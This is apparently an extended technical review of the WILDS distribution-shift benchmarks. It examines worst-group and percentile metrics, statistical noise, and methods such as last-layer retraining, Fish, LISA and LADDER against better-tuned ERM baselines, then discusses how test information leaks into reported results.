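A classifier can do badly on a group because its features lack the necessary information or because its final layer weights them badly. To find out which, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained BERT with ERM, then replaced the final layer with one trained on a subset of the validation set with the same number of comments from every group. They trained the new layer on ten different balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. A comment that belonged to several groups counted towards the smallest.

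Retraining raised worst-group accuracy on the 16 groups from 55.6 (0.6) to 70.1 (0.8), about the same as the 69.9 listed for Group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 92.1 to 87.2. If the validation set has the same proportions as the test set, its smallest group has about 175 comments, so each balanced subset had at most about 2,800. The features from standard training were therefore good enough to match Group DRO's worst-group accuracy after retraining with a few thousand labelled comments. The comparison slightly favours retraining, because it learns from validation comments that Group DRO uses only to choose its settings.

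Izmailov and colleagues then retrained the last layers of models from several methods, as they did for the satellite images. Across six datasets, including the four-group version of CivilComments, retraining on features from Group DRO and other balancing methods gave results at most one or two points better than retraining on ERM's features. Retraining the last layer did not improve the best Group DRO models, except on FMoW. They conclude that Group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better.

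Hill, LaBonte and colleagues later found, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), that the benefit comes from the balance of the data and not from the two-stage procedure. They varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage and for the retraining data. Retraining beat ERM only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. On CivilComments, retraining on data with a given ratio scored almost the same as training a whole BERT model with ERM on data with that ratio. They had first suspected that features collapse onto class averages during training and that fresh data avoid this, but they found little sign of such a collapse in training of normal length.

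In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that balanced retraining can improve performance on the worst group, but that the models remain susceptible to misleading clues.

### What a worst-group score leaves open

On the 16 groups, class balancing, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all score between 69 and 70. This could be a limit of the methods, but crowdworkers may also disagree more about comments that mention certain identities. No model can reliably predict a label that depends on which crowdworkers voted.

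A test-to-test comparison for each identity would help separate the two explanations, but the developers considered it infeasible because the groups are too small to train an accurate model on. The dataset therefore has no in-distribution score for any single group, and it is unknown how much of the 36-point gap between ERM's average and worst-group accuracy a better method could close.

The score is also imprecise because the groups are small. With 520 comments and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error from the choice of comments alone is 2.0 points. Taking the lowest of 16 such accuracies also biases the score somewhat downward, since the lowest-scoring group tends to be one whose test comments happened to be hard. Differences of a point or two between methods on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

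Equal accuracy across groups is only one idea of fairness, and it conflicts with others. In the table of accuracies by identity, 49% to 57% of the model's flags are correct for each identity. The model treats the identities nearly alike by that measure, but it wrongly flags harmless comments about Black people at almost four times the rate of those about Christians. When one group's comments are toxic more often than another's, an imperfect classifier generally cannot equalise both accuracy across groups and the share of flags that are correct.

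A high worst-group score can come with many false positives. About half the comments this model flags are harmless. Across many models and datasets, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy goes with lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest share of correct predictions among those a model makes for any one class.

Worst-group accuracy gives equal weight to harmless comments that the model flags and toxic comments that it misses. Koh and colleagues note that a real moderation system might weight these errors differently and set its threshold accordingly. They replaced the original competition's metric partly because it included separate ranking scores for each identity, which can be misleading unless the system can set a different threshold for each one. Passing uncertain comments to human moderators may not solve the problem of low accuracy on minority groups. Koh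 and colleagues cite research in which letting a classifier abstain when unsure sometimes further reduced accuracy on those groups.

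## Amazon and Py150: new reviewers and new code repositories

CivilComments has only 16 groups, so models can be scored by their accuracy on the worst one. Amazon treats each reviewer as a group and has 1,334 reviewers in its test set, so its score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In Py150 the domains are code repositories, and the score counts only predictions of class and method names. ERM loses accuracy on new reviewers and repositories, and CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all score lower than ERM on both datasets.

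### Star ratings from new reviewers

The Amazon model reads the text of a product review and predicts its rating, from one to five stars. Koh and colleagues took reviewers with at least 150 usable reviews each and assigned them to the sets at random:

| Set | Reviewers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,252 | 245,502 |
| ID validation | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| ID test | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
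| OOD validation | 1,334 others | 100,050 |
| OOD test | 1,334 others | 100,050 |

Every reviewer in an evaluation set contributes exactly 75 reviews. The developers removed repeated texts, so identical reviews do not count as separate evidence. The model is DistilBERT, as on CivilComments. The "equal class weights" row below shows ERM with the same total weight on each star rating.

| Method | 10th percentile, familiar reviewers | 10th percentile, new reviewers | Average, familiar reviewers | Average, new reviewers |
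|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.3 (0.0) | 53.8 (0.8) | 74.7 (0.1) | 71.9 (0.1) |
| CORAL | 55.1 (0.4) | 52.9 (0.8) | 73.4 (0.2) | 71.1 (0.3) |
| IRM | 54.7 (0.0) | 52.4 (0.8) | 72.9 (0.2) | 70.5 (0.3) |
| Group DRO | 55.8 (1.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 72.5 (0.3) | 70.0 (0.5) |
| Equal class weights | 54.4 (0.4) | 52.0 (0.0) | 70.7 (0.4) | 68.6 (0.6) |

ERM's accuracy for individual new reviewers ranges from 12.0% to 100.0%. A worst-reviewer score would therefore depend on one person, for whom the model got 9 of 75 reviews right.

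### How much of the 18-point gap is chance?

As noted earlier, part of Amazon's official gap of 18.1 points (71.9 on average against 53.8 at the 10th percentile) is chance. Suppose the model had a 71.9% chance of being right on every review. It would get about 54 of a reviewer's 75 reviews right, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{75 \times 0.719 \times 0.281} \approx 3.9 \text{ reviews, or } 5.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

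Even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer, its measured accuracy would fall well below average for some of them by chance. Koh and colleagues calculate that the 10th percentile would be 65.4%, 6.5 points below the average.

Subtracting 6.5 from 18.1 suggests that about a third of the gap is noise, but this overstates the role of chance. A reviewer for whom the model is really bad can be lucky or unlucky in the 75 reviews, so the two kinds of spread partly cancel. If both are roughly bell-shaped, their squares add:

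$$18.1^2 \approx 6.5^2 + 16.9^2$$

The gap would therefore still be about 17 points with thousands of test reviews per person. This figure is rough, because a score of 12.0% is too far from the average to fit a bell curve.

Most of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile is already present among familiar reviewers, where it is 17.4 points. Moving to new reviewers lowers the 10th percentile by 3.5 points and the average by 2.8, so it widens the gap by only 0.7. The 10th percentile also falls by 3.5 points between the two validation sets (58.7 against 55.2). Unfamiliarity lowers performance by about three points nearly across the board, and the rest of the gap is a stable difference between people.

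Part of that difference may be impossible to remove because, as Koh and colleagues point out, some reviewers might not write reviews that reveal their rating. In their sample reviews, one reviewer gave five stars to a pair of shoes while complaining that the colour faded very quickly, and another gave four stars to a product that worked well but tilted forward a little. A test-to-test comparison on the reviewers for whom the model does poorly could show how much of the gap can be closed, but there are too few reviews per person to run one. Equal class weights lowered both the 10th percentile and the average, so uneven numbers of one-star and five-star reviews don't seem to be the cause.

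### One review in 75

With 75 reviews, a reviewer's accuracy can only be a multiple of 1.33 points. Getting 40 right gives 53.3%, and getting 41 right gives 54.7%. Many reviewers have the same accuracy, so the 10th percentile also moves in steps of 1.33 points.

The published scores are averages over runs, which hides the steps. Assuming three runs per method, and a 10th percentile that falls on a whole number of reviews each time, only one set of results fits each published average and spread:

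| Method | 10th percentile, new reviewers | Reviews right out of 75 in the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 (0.8) | 40, 40, 41 |
| Group DRO | 53.3 (0.0) | 40, 40, 40 |
| CORAL | 52.9 (0.8) | 39, 40, 40 |
| IRM | 52.4 (0.8) | 39, 39, 40 |
| Equal class weights | 52.0 (0.0) | 39, 39, 39 |

The three specialised algorithms and ERM are within about one review of each other on the official metric, so it can barely rank them. Average accuracy is a finer measure because it uses all 100,050 test reviews, and the differences there are clear. Group DRO is 1.9 points below ERM, with a spread of 0.5 across runs. The algorithms make the model somewhat worse, but there is little evidence that they particularly hurt the reviewers it serves badly.

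Later methods have moved the score by similar amounts. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tested Fish, an algorithm that favours training steps that suit several domains at once, on an older version of the dataset with 1.4 million reviews. Fish matched ERM at the 10th percentile but had a lower average accuracy. On the WILDS leaderboard, ERM scores 54.2 and a later algorithm, LISA, scores 54.7, a difference of one review in one of three runs. LISA's average accuracy is 1.3 points lower than ERM's.

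### Telling the model about the reviewer

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, argue that Amazon differs from most image datasets because the right answer depends on the domain. Two reviewers can write the same review and give different star ratings.

They prove a lower bound on what information about the reviewer is worth. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest lead, in probability, that the most likely rating has over the second most likely one once the reviewer information is known. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that information about two randomly chosen reviewers would lead to different best predictions for the same text. The best classifier with the information is then more accurate than the best one without it by at least

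$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

If $\gamma$ were 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.3, the gain would be at least 3 percentage points. However, $\gamma$ has to hold for every text, so a single kind of review for which four and five stars are almost equally likely brings it close to zero and makes the guarantee nearly useless. The guarantee also applies only to ideal classifiers, which real training may not reach.

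In their Amazon experiment, Zhu and colleagues added 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, to the model's input. They used a newer text model that accepts longer inputs.

| Method | 10th percentile, new reviewers | Average, new reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, review only | 55.1 (0.8) | 72.2 (1.1) |
| D3G | 54.7 (0.0) | 71.8 (0.1) |
| ERM, review plus 20 others by the same person | 56.4 (0.8) | 73.4 (0.1) |

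The gain at the 10th percentile is 1.3 points, which is again one review in 75 and not much larger than the spread across runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that D3G, which did well on FMoW with one final classifier per region, is less suited to datasets with many domains and little labelled data in each.

In their other text experiment, several people rated the same sentences for sentiment and disagreed about 40% of the time. Adding each person's demographic profile to the input raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. The much smaller gain on Amazon could mean that reviewers' rating habits differ less, or that a person's other reviews reveal little about those habits without the star ratings. Including the stars from a few earlier reviews would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment would no longer be domain generalization.

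### Completing code in new repositories

Py150 consists of 150,000 Python files from GitHub. The model predicts the next token from the preceding code, as an autocomplete tool does. The training set has 79,866 files from 5,477 repositories, and the OOD test set has 39,974 files from 2,471 other repositories. The ID test set has 20,000 different files from the training repositories.

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGPT, a language model pretrained on a large collection of code called CodeSearchNet. They assigned every repository found in both CodeSearchNet and Py150 to the training set. Otherwise, the model might have been pretrained on code from the "new" repositories.

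The table gives ERM's accuracy by type of token. The row for other tokens is a calculation from the published accuracies and token counts.

| Tokens | Share of the OOD test tokens | Familiar repositories | New repositories | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and method names | 12% | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| All other tokens | 88% | 74.4 | 69.8 | 4.6 |
| All tokens | 100% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 4.9 |

Names are harder to predict than other tokens in new repositories, though not in familiar ones, because many names exist only in one project. After code that starts a program with Python's standard `subprocess` module, `communicate` is a likely next name in any repository. But one of the training files uses a small package called EasyRec, and the right next name there is `get_item_type`. A model can hardly guess this unless it has seen the package or the name appears earlier in the file. It may have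 learned such names from other files in a familiar repository, but in a new one it has only the code before the gap, in blocks of 256 tokens.

Punctuation and keywords, by contrast, make up 41% of the test tokens, and Python's grammar largely determines them in every project. The other tokens still lose 4.6 points in total, probably because they include variable names and text strings, which also differ between projects.

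### A smaller gap and a worse model

These are the accuracies on class and method names for all four methods, with each repository as a domain:

| Method | Familiar repositories | New repositories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) | 7.5 |
| Group DRO | 70.8 (0.0) | 65.9 (0.1) | 4.9 |
| CORAL | 70.6 (0.0) | 65.9 (0.1) | 4.7 |
| IRM | 67.3 (1.1) | 64.3 (0.2) | 3.0 |

On Py150, IRM is 8.1 points worse than ERM on familiar repositories and 3.6 points worse on new ones, so no programmer would prefer it for either kind. IRM still has the smallest gap between the two, and ERM the largest, but only because IRM lost more on familiar repositories, where ERM was strongest. IRM also has a smaller gap and lower scores than ERM on RxRx1. The same is true on a smaller scale of Group DRO on Amazon, where the gap between the average and the 10th percentile is 16.7 points instead of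 ERM's 18.1 and both scores are lower.

The four methods also lie almost exactly on a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy on new repositories} \approx 64.3 + 0.44 \times (\text{accuracy on familiar repositories} - 67.3)$$

The line through IRM and ERM predicts 65.9 for Group DRO and 65.8 for CORAL, and both scored 65.9 in the experiment. For each point of accuracy that a method loses on familiar repositories, it loses a little under half a point on new ones, so the gap shrinks as a model gets worse. A model that ignored its input and always predicted the same name would have almost no gap.

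The evidence is limited to four points, all from one pretrained model, but it gives no sign that any of the algorithms learned something that helps specifically in new repositories. To show that, a method would have to score above the line. The simplest way for a method to be useful is to score above ERM on new repositories, whether or not the gap shrinks. The ID score is still worth reporting because it shows whether a low OOD score comes from poor transfer or from a model that learned too little.

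CORAL and Group DRO work very differently, yet their results on Py150 are nearly identical. Both sample the repositories equally, which may explain most of their loss in accuracy, but the published results include no run with equal sampling alone.

### Code models since 2025

Code completion systems now typically search a repository's other files and add relevant parts to the model's input, which *CARET* (2026) calls the standard remedy when a completion depends on other files. They can often use the code after the gap as well. They can therefore look up a project's own names, whereas the WILDS model had to have learned them or find them in a short stretch of one file. Models pretrained on large amounts of public code have also probably seen many of the Py150 test repositories, so running them on the original split would not measure performance on unfamiliar code.

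The closest recent counterpart to the WILDS comparison asks models to write whole classes instead of predicting single tokens. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, gave seven models the skeleton of each Python class (its method names, parameters and documentation) and had them write the rest. They took 200 classes from CodeSearchNet, which the models had probably trained on, and 200 from repositories created after March 2025, which they had not. The models passed 25% to 34% of the tests on average. Six of the seven showed no significant difference between the two sets, and the difference for the seventh, GPT-OSS, was negligible in size.

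The small gap doesn't necessarily mean that unfamiliar repositories no longer matter, because scores were low on both sides, as they were for IRM. The same models passed 84% to 89% on a set of classes that researchers wrote by hand for testing. On real code, they had no access to the rest of the repository, so they lacked the project's own names for old and new code alike. Many of their failures there were errors that Python raises when a program uses a name that an object doesn't have. The "familiar" label is also uncertain, because CodeSearchNet contains separate functions and the models may never have trained on the complete classes.

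*SWE-Bench Pro* compares how well models working as agents fix bugs or add features in real public and private repositories. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of 731 tasks from public repositories and 15.7% of 276 tasks from the private repositories of start-ups. Most of this 26-point difference may have nothing to do with familiarity. The tasks are different, so this is a train-to-train comparison at best, and the test conditions may differ too. The launch announcement, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports only 23.3% for GPT-5 on the public tasks, and a smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.1, from 22.7% to 17.8%. Newer models still do worse on the private code. According to Morph, a software vendor that copied the leaderboards in September 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones.

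In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided unequal tasks by making familiar repositories look unfamiliar. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from popular Python projects. A translation layer between the agent and the code consistently replaced the project's own names, so that `QuerySet`, for example, became `LedgerSuite`. The code's behavior and the tests did not change.

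| Model | Original repository | Names replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |

Replacing names did more harm than any other single change. Rewording the bug report lowered performance by at most 2.0 points, and reordering or rewriting the code lowered it by at most 3.4. The agents also had to search much more. One agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

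These drops are similar in size to the 7.5-point gap on class and method names in Py150, but Py150 compares projects that were in the training data with projects that were not, while here the project is the same and only its names change. The new names may also be less helpful in themselves, since `LedgerSuite` describes a set of database queries poorly. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with the original repositories and with all the changes applied together, which suggests that the changes do not make tasks inherently harder. But 19 solved tasks are limited evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the same changes reduced the number of tasks the model solved by about a quarter, and a quarter of 19 is only about five tasks, not much more than the variation to expect by chance.

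## Later algorithms and better-tuned baselines

After WILDS appeared, researchers developed new algorithms for it and reported that several scored higher than Koh and colleagues' ERM baselines. On FMoW, however, smaller batches, a higher learning rate and more frequent validation checks improved ERM's score by about as much as the new algorithms had improved on the baseline.

### The leaderboard rules

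A submission to the WILDS leaderboard needs results from at least three random seeds, or ten on Camelyon17, and submitters may not use the test data to train or choose a model. The WILDS developers list entries separately if they use extra data or a technique made for one dataset. Weecology's *submission guidelines* for MillionTrees, a benchmark for finding trees in aerial images, are similar.

Submitters have to enforce the test-data rule themselves, because the WILDS software gives users the test labels along with the test inputs. Running ERM once on each of the ten datasets takes 67 hours in total on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, according to the code's instructions as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. With the required number of seeds, that comes to at least 215 hours before any tuning. This computing time is probably why most papers cover only some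 of the datasets.

### Fish: matching gradients between domains

A training step moves a model's parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each domain has its own gradient. A small step against one domain's gradient also lowers the loss in another domain if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. In a model with two parameters, for example, the gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ have an inner product of $4 - 1 = 3$, so a step for either domain helps both, while $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have an inner product of $1 - 4 = -3$, so a step for one domain hurts the other.

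The researchers behind *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* add the average inner product over all pairs of the $S$ training domains to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \text{average loss} \;-\; \gamma\,\frac{2}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

Here $G_i$ is the gradient in domain $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much agreement counts. Minimizing this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Their algorithm, Fish, approximates it with ordinary training steps:

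1. Make a copy of the model.
2. Go through several domains in random order. For each one, draw a minibatch from that domain alone and take one training step on the copy.
3. Move the original model a small part of the way towards the copy (1% on most of the WILDS datasets), then start again.

This works because each step on the copy starts where the previous one ended. With two domains and a small step size $\alpha$, the copy moves on average by approximately

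$$-\alpha\,(G_1 + G_2) \;+\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\,(G_1 \cdot G_2)$$

The first term is the usual ERM step. The second is much smaller and pushes the model towards parameters where the two gradients agree.

An artificial example from the same paper shows what this can achieve. Half the inputs have every feature off and the label 0. Another 40% have the label 1 and two features on, a stable one and a clue that differs between domains. The last 10% have only the stable feature on, and 30% of these have the label 1. A model that uses the stable feature is right 93% of the time in every domain. A model that uses the clues is right 97% of the time in the training domains but only 57% in a new domain with a different clue. ERM learned the clues and scored 97% in the training domains and 57% in the new one, while Fish scored 93% in both.

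### LISA: mixing selected examples

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, changed the training data instead of the objective. Their algorithm, LISA, builds on mixup, which blends two training examples and their labels:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The ratio $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup blends any two examples, while LISA pairs examples either with the same label from different domains or with different labels from the same domain. In the first case, the label stays the same but the blend mixes the characteristics of the two domains. For example, a blend of tumour patches from two hospitals is still labelled as tumour, but its staining is between the two, so staining becomes less useful for predicting the label.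 Training is then the same as in ERM, with the blended examples in place of the originals. For text, LISA blends a language model's internal features, since words cannot be averaged.

On the five WILDS datasets that Yao and colleagues tested, LISA mixed only examples with the same label. On three of these, Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, it ignored the domains and mixed any two examples with the same label, because this gave the best results. Yao and colleagues suggest that domains and labels are only weakly linked in these three datasets, so a wider choice of pairs helps more.

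### How Fish and LISA compare with ERM

The table gives test scores in each dataset's official metric, with standard deviations in brackets. The last two columns show each algorithm's lead over ERM divided by the standard error of the difference, calculated as for Camelyon17. The threshold for significance is again about 2.1 standard errors with ten seeds and 2.8 with three.

| Dataset | ERM | Fish | LISA | Fish's lead ÷ SE | LISA's lead ÷ SE |
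|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (10 seeds) | 70.3 (6.4) | 74.7 (7.1) | 77.1 (6.5) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 34.6 (0.2) | 35.5 (0.7) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 10.1 (1.5) | 31.9 (0.8) | −22 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 54.7 (0.0) | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 71.1 | 72.6 | – | – |
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 22.0 (0.0) | – | −12 | – |

Fish outperforms ERM on FMoW and CivilComments, roughly matches it on Amazon, and does much worse on iWildCam and RxRx1. Its lead on Camelyon17 could be due to chance. On PovertyMap, its overall correlation was 0.80, against 0.78 for ERM, but the difference is within the spread and overall correlation is not the official metric. Fish's developers attribute its poor results to the large number of domains in some datasets, but this doesn't explain the result on RxRx1, which has only 33 training experiments.

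LISA scores above ERM on all five datasets where Yao and colleagues tested it. Its lead is clear on FMoW and RxRx1, only just exceeds the noise on Camelyon17, and is within the noise on Amazon.

It is less clear how much of the gains comes from the mechanisms the algorithms are named for. Fish's developers repeated the FMoW experiment with images grouped randomly instead of by domain. Fish scored 34.3 (0.6), the random version 33.4 (1.7) and ERM 31.7 (1.0). Most of the gain remained without domain information, and the 0.9 points added by grouping by domain are less than one standard error. On an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, however, Fish scored 100% and the random version 50%, no better than guessing.

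Fish's results also depend on its starting point. On most of the datasets, it fine-tunes a model that has had some ERM training. On Camelyon17, its accuracy was 79.1% when it started from a model that had seen 10% of the data, but 63.5% when it started from a fully trained one. On FMoW and iWildCam, the fully trained starting point was the best. The 15.6-point gap on Camelyon17 is more than three times Fish's lead over ERM, although the spread across seeds was large (12.3 and 8.2). The published comparison gives only test scores, so it is unclear whether validation data would have led to the same choice.

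Yao and colleagues compared LISA with two other forms of mixing:

| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing any two examples | 71.2 (5.3) | 34.2 (0.5) | 26.5 (0.5) |
| Mixing within the same label and domain | 75.5 (6.7) | 32.2 (1.2) | 24.4 (0.2) |
| LISA | 77.1 (6.5) | 35.5 (0.7) | 31.9 (0.8) |

On Camelyon17, mixing patches from the same hospital gives 5.2 points of LISA's 6.8-point gain, even though it does nothing to blur the differences between hospitals. The remaining 1.6 points are about half a standard error. LISA's choice of which examples to mix matters most on RxRx1, where both alternative ways of choosing them did worse than ERM.

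### LADDER: weighting classifiers by similarity

Fish and LISA both train a single model for all domains. The 2026 algorithm LADDER, introduced in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, starts from the idea that the right prediction rule can differ between domains, and that domains that look alike should have similar rules. It works in four steps:

1. Train two sets of features together. One serves to predict the label, and a penalty discourages it from carrying information about the domain. The other, called style, serves to tell the domains apart.
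2. Freeze both sets, and train a separate final classifier for each training domain on the label features.
3. For a new domain, collect unlabelled images and compute their style features. Measure how far this collection is from each training domain's collection, using the average distance the points would have to move to turn one into the other.
4. Take the $K$ nearest training domains and average their classifiers' outputs, giving domain $e$ at distance $d_e$ the weight

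$$w_e = \frac{e^{-d_e/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how much more weight the nearest domains get. If two training cameras are at distances 1.0 and 1.5 from a new one and $\tau$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

LADDER needs a group of unlabelled images from the new domain before it can make predictions. Ecologists with a new camera would have these, but ERM does without them, so the comparison slightly favours LADDER. Its developers ran five seeds per method:

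| Method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, same experiments | 46.7 (1.0) | 30.7 (1.9) | 42.3 (5.5) | 11.2 (1.4) |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7 (0.3) | 30.5 (1.2) | 44.4 (1.0) | 4.5 (0.3) |
| LADDER | 50.2 (0.3) | 31.5 (0.7) | 61.7 (1.8) | 11.6 (0.7) |
| ERM, Koh and colleagues | 53.0 (0.6) | 32.3 (1.3) | 71.6 (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |

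LADDER has clearly higher average accuracy than the ERM in the same experiments, but its leads on the official metrics, 0.8 points in FMoW's worst region and 0.4 in iWildCam macro F1, are both less than one standard error. Using equal weights instead of LADDER's lowers accuracy by 17 points on iWildCam, but lowers average accuracy by only half a point on FMoW. ARM-CML, another method that uses groups of unlabelled test images, had a higher macro F1 on iWildCam, 14.7.

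A bigger problem is that the ERM baseline from 2020, in the bottom row of the table, beats LADDER on all four measures. The comparison is unfair on iWildCam, because the LADDER experiments used only 64 training cameras instead of 243. On FMoW, they used a pretrained ResNet-50 instead of a DenseNet-121. These experiments show only that LADDER improves a weak starting model, though it may well improve a stronger one too.

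### A better-tuned ERM

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) examined the strength of the official ERM baselines in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*. They reran the official code for iWildCam and FMoW with small changes to the training settings and model selection, and added no new algorithm.

The official code checks the validation score only at the end of each epoch, so it can miss a better model partway through an epoch. Irie and colleagues checked every 1,000 training steps on iWildCam. This raised accuracy at the validation cameras from 64.7% to 66.6% and macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. The 2.1-point gain in macro F1 is larger than CORAL's 1.8-point lead over ERM, though that lead was measured at the test cameras.

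The best model also depends on the metric. In the same training runs, the model with the best validation accuracy had 66.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 36.6, while the model with the best macro F1 had 64.1% accuracy and a macro F1 of 38.3. A researcher who chooses one model and reports both metrics therefore understates at least one of them, and two papers that choose by different metrics are not directly comparable. Irie and colleagues recommend choosing a separate model for each metric and reporting how each was chosen.

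Validation scores also predicted test scores poorly on iWildCam. The two models differed by 2.5 points in validation accuracy, but the one with the lower validation score did slightly better on the test cameras, 69.0% to 68.6%. The validation and test cameras differ from each other as well as from the training cameras, so a gain on one set may not carry over to the other. Developers therefore have no reliable way to choose between models, since the rules forbid using test scores.

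On FMoW, Irie and colleagues changed the batch size (the number of images per training step), then tripled the learning rate and checked validation scores every 200 steps. They selected each of their own models in the table by its worst-region accuracy on the validation images.

| Training | Worst region, validation | Worst region, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Koh and colleagues (batch size 64) | 48.9 (0.6) | 32.3 (1.3) | 53.0 (0.6) |
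| ERM rerun, batch size 64 | 50.2 (1.2) | 31.4 (0.9) | 51.9 (0.4) |
| ERM, batch size 32 | 51.0 (0.9) | 33.6 (1.6) | 52.5 (0.5) |
| ERM, batch size 20 | 52.4 (0.8) | 34.4 (0.3) | 52.5 (0.2) |
| ERM, batch size 20, higher learning rate, more checks | 52.5 (1.0) | 34.8 (1.5) | 55.6 (0.2) |
| Fish | 49.5 (2.3) | 34.6 (0.2) | 51.8 (0.3) |

ERM's worst-region score rose by 3.4 points (3.4 standard errors) from the rerun to the final settings. The final score is 2.5 points (2.2 standard errors) higher than the one Koh and colleagues published, a gain about the same size as Fish's 2.3 points. Validation scores also rose with each change, so a researcher who never looked at the test set would have found the same settings.

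Tuning also raised worst-region accuracy on held-out images from the training years, from 57.0 in the rerun to 60.9 with the final settings. The train-to-train gap was 25.6 points before tuning and 26.1 after, so the tuned model is more accurate on both familiar and shifted data but no less affected by the shift.

Irie and colleagues also counted the species at each iWildCam camera. No camera has more than 24 of the 182 labels, and half have fewer than five. They warn that this could cause problems for algorithms that group photos by camera, but did not test whether it does. It might for CORAL, which penalizes differences in average features between cameras, because a camera that photographs mostly turkeys should have different average features from one that photographs mostly ocelots.

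### How much of the progress survives?

On FMoW, the reported gains over ERM mostly disappear once ERM is tuned. LISA's worst-region accuracy of 35.5% is 0.7 points above the tuned ERM, with a standard error of 0.9. Fish matches the tuned ERM in the worst region but is 3.8 points lower in average accuracy. These comparisons favour ERM, since Fish and LISA might also improve with smaller batches and a higher learning rate. A fair test would tune all three equally, as in DomainBed.

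On CivilComments, comparing later algorithms with ERM is misleading because sampling the groups equally often closes most of the gap. Idrissi and colleagues reached 72.0 this way, although with a larger language model, and Fish's 71.1 and LISA's 72.6 are both within one standard deviation of that result.

LISA's gains on RxRx1 and Camelyon17 have held up better, partly because no one has rerun ERM as carefully on either dataset. The 2.0-point gain on RxRx1 is more convincing and amounts to a fifth of the 9.9-point gap in the mixed-to-test comparison. On Camelyon17, ERM's score changed by 4.5 points depending on which validation data the developers used, so LISA's 6.8-point lead is less impressive than it looks.

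The remaining gains are therefore small compared with the gaps, and the clearest one comes from a method that ignores domains on that dataset.

### Test information that leaks into the results

Even a careful comparison can overstate how well algorithms generalize. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues identify two ways information about the test data can leak into the results.

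Most of these experiments start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the test images resemble ImageNet, a good score may come from the pretraining and not from anything the model learned in the training domains. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuning the whole network with training only the final layer, which relies heavily on the pretrained features. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, training only the final layer reached 67.9% accuracy and fine-tuning reached 65.5%. When the network was pretrained on the same kind of images without their labels, training only the final layer reached 43.4% and fine-tuning reached 57.3%. They therefore recommend pretraining without labels or training from scratch.

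They did not test WILDS, where the risk differs between datasets. The standard Camelyon17 models train from scratch, and satellite images look little like ImageNet photos. iWildCam is closer, but on Terra Incognita, another camera-trap dataset, fine-tuning the whole network was much better, at 48.1% against 37.6%. This suggests that pretraining doesn't account for most of the performance there.

Test data can also leak through model selection. Developers who look at test scores while choosing settings, or deciding which settings to search, will report scores that are too high. In four experiments by Yu and colleagues, choosing models on test data raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. Choosing one setting for three test domains at once, instead of one for each, reduced this gain by 35% to 79%. Many of the reported gains on WILDS are only one to three points, so a leak of this size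 would matter. The risk is greatest on datasets such as iWildCam, where validation scores are a poor guide to test performance and developers are most tempted to look at test scores.

### The benchmark in 2026

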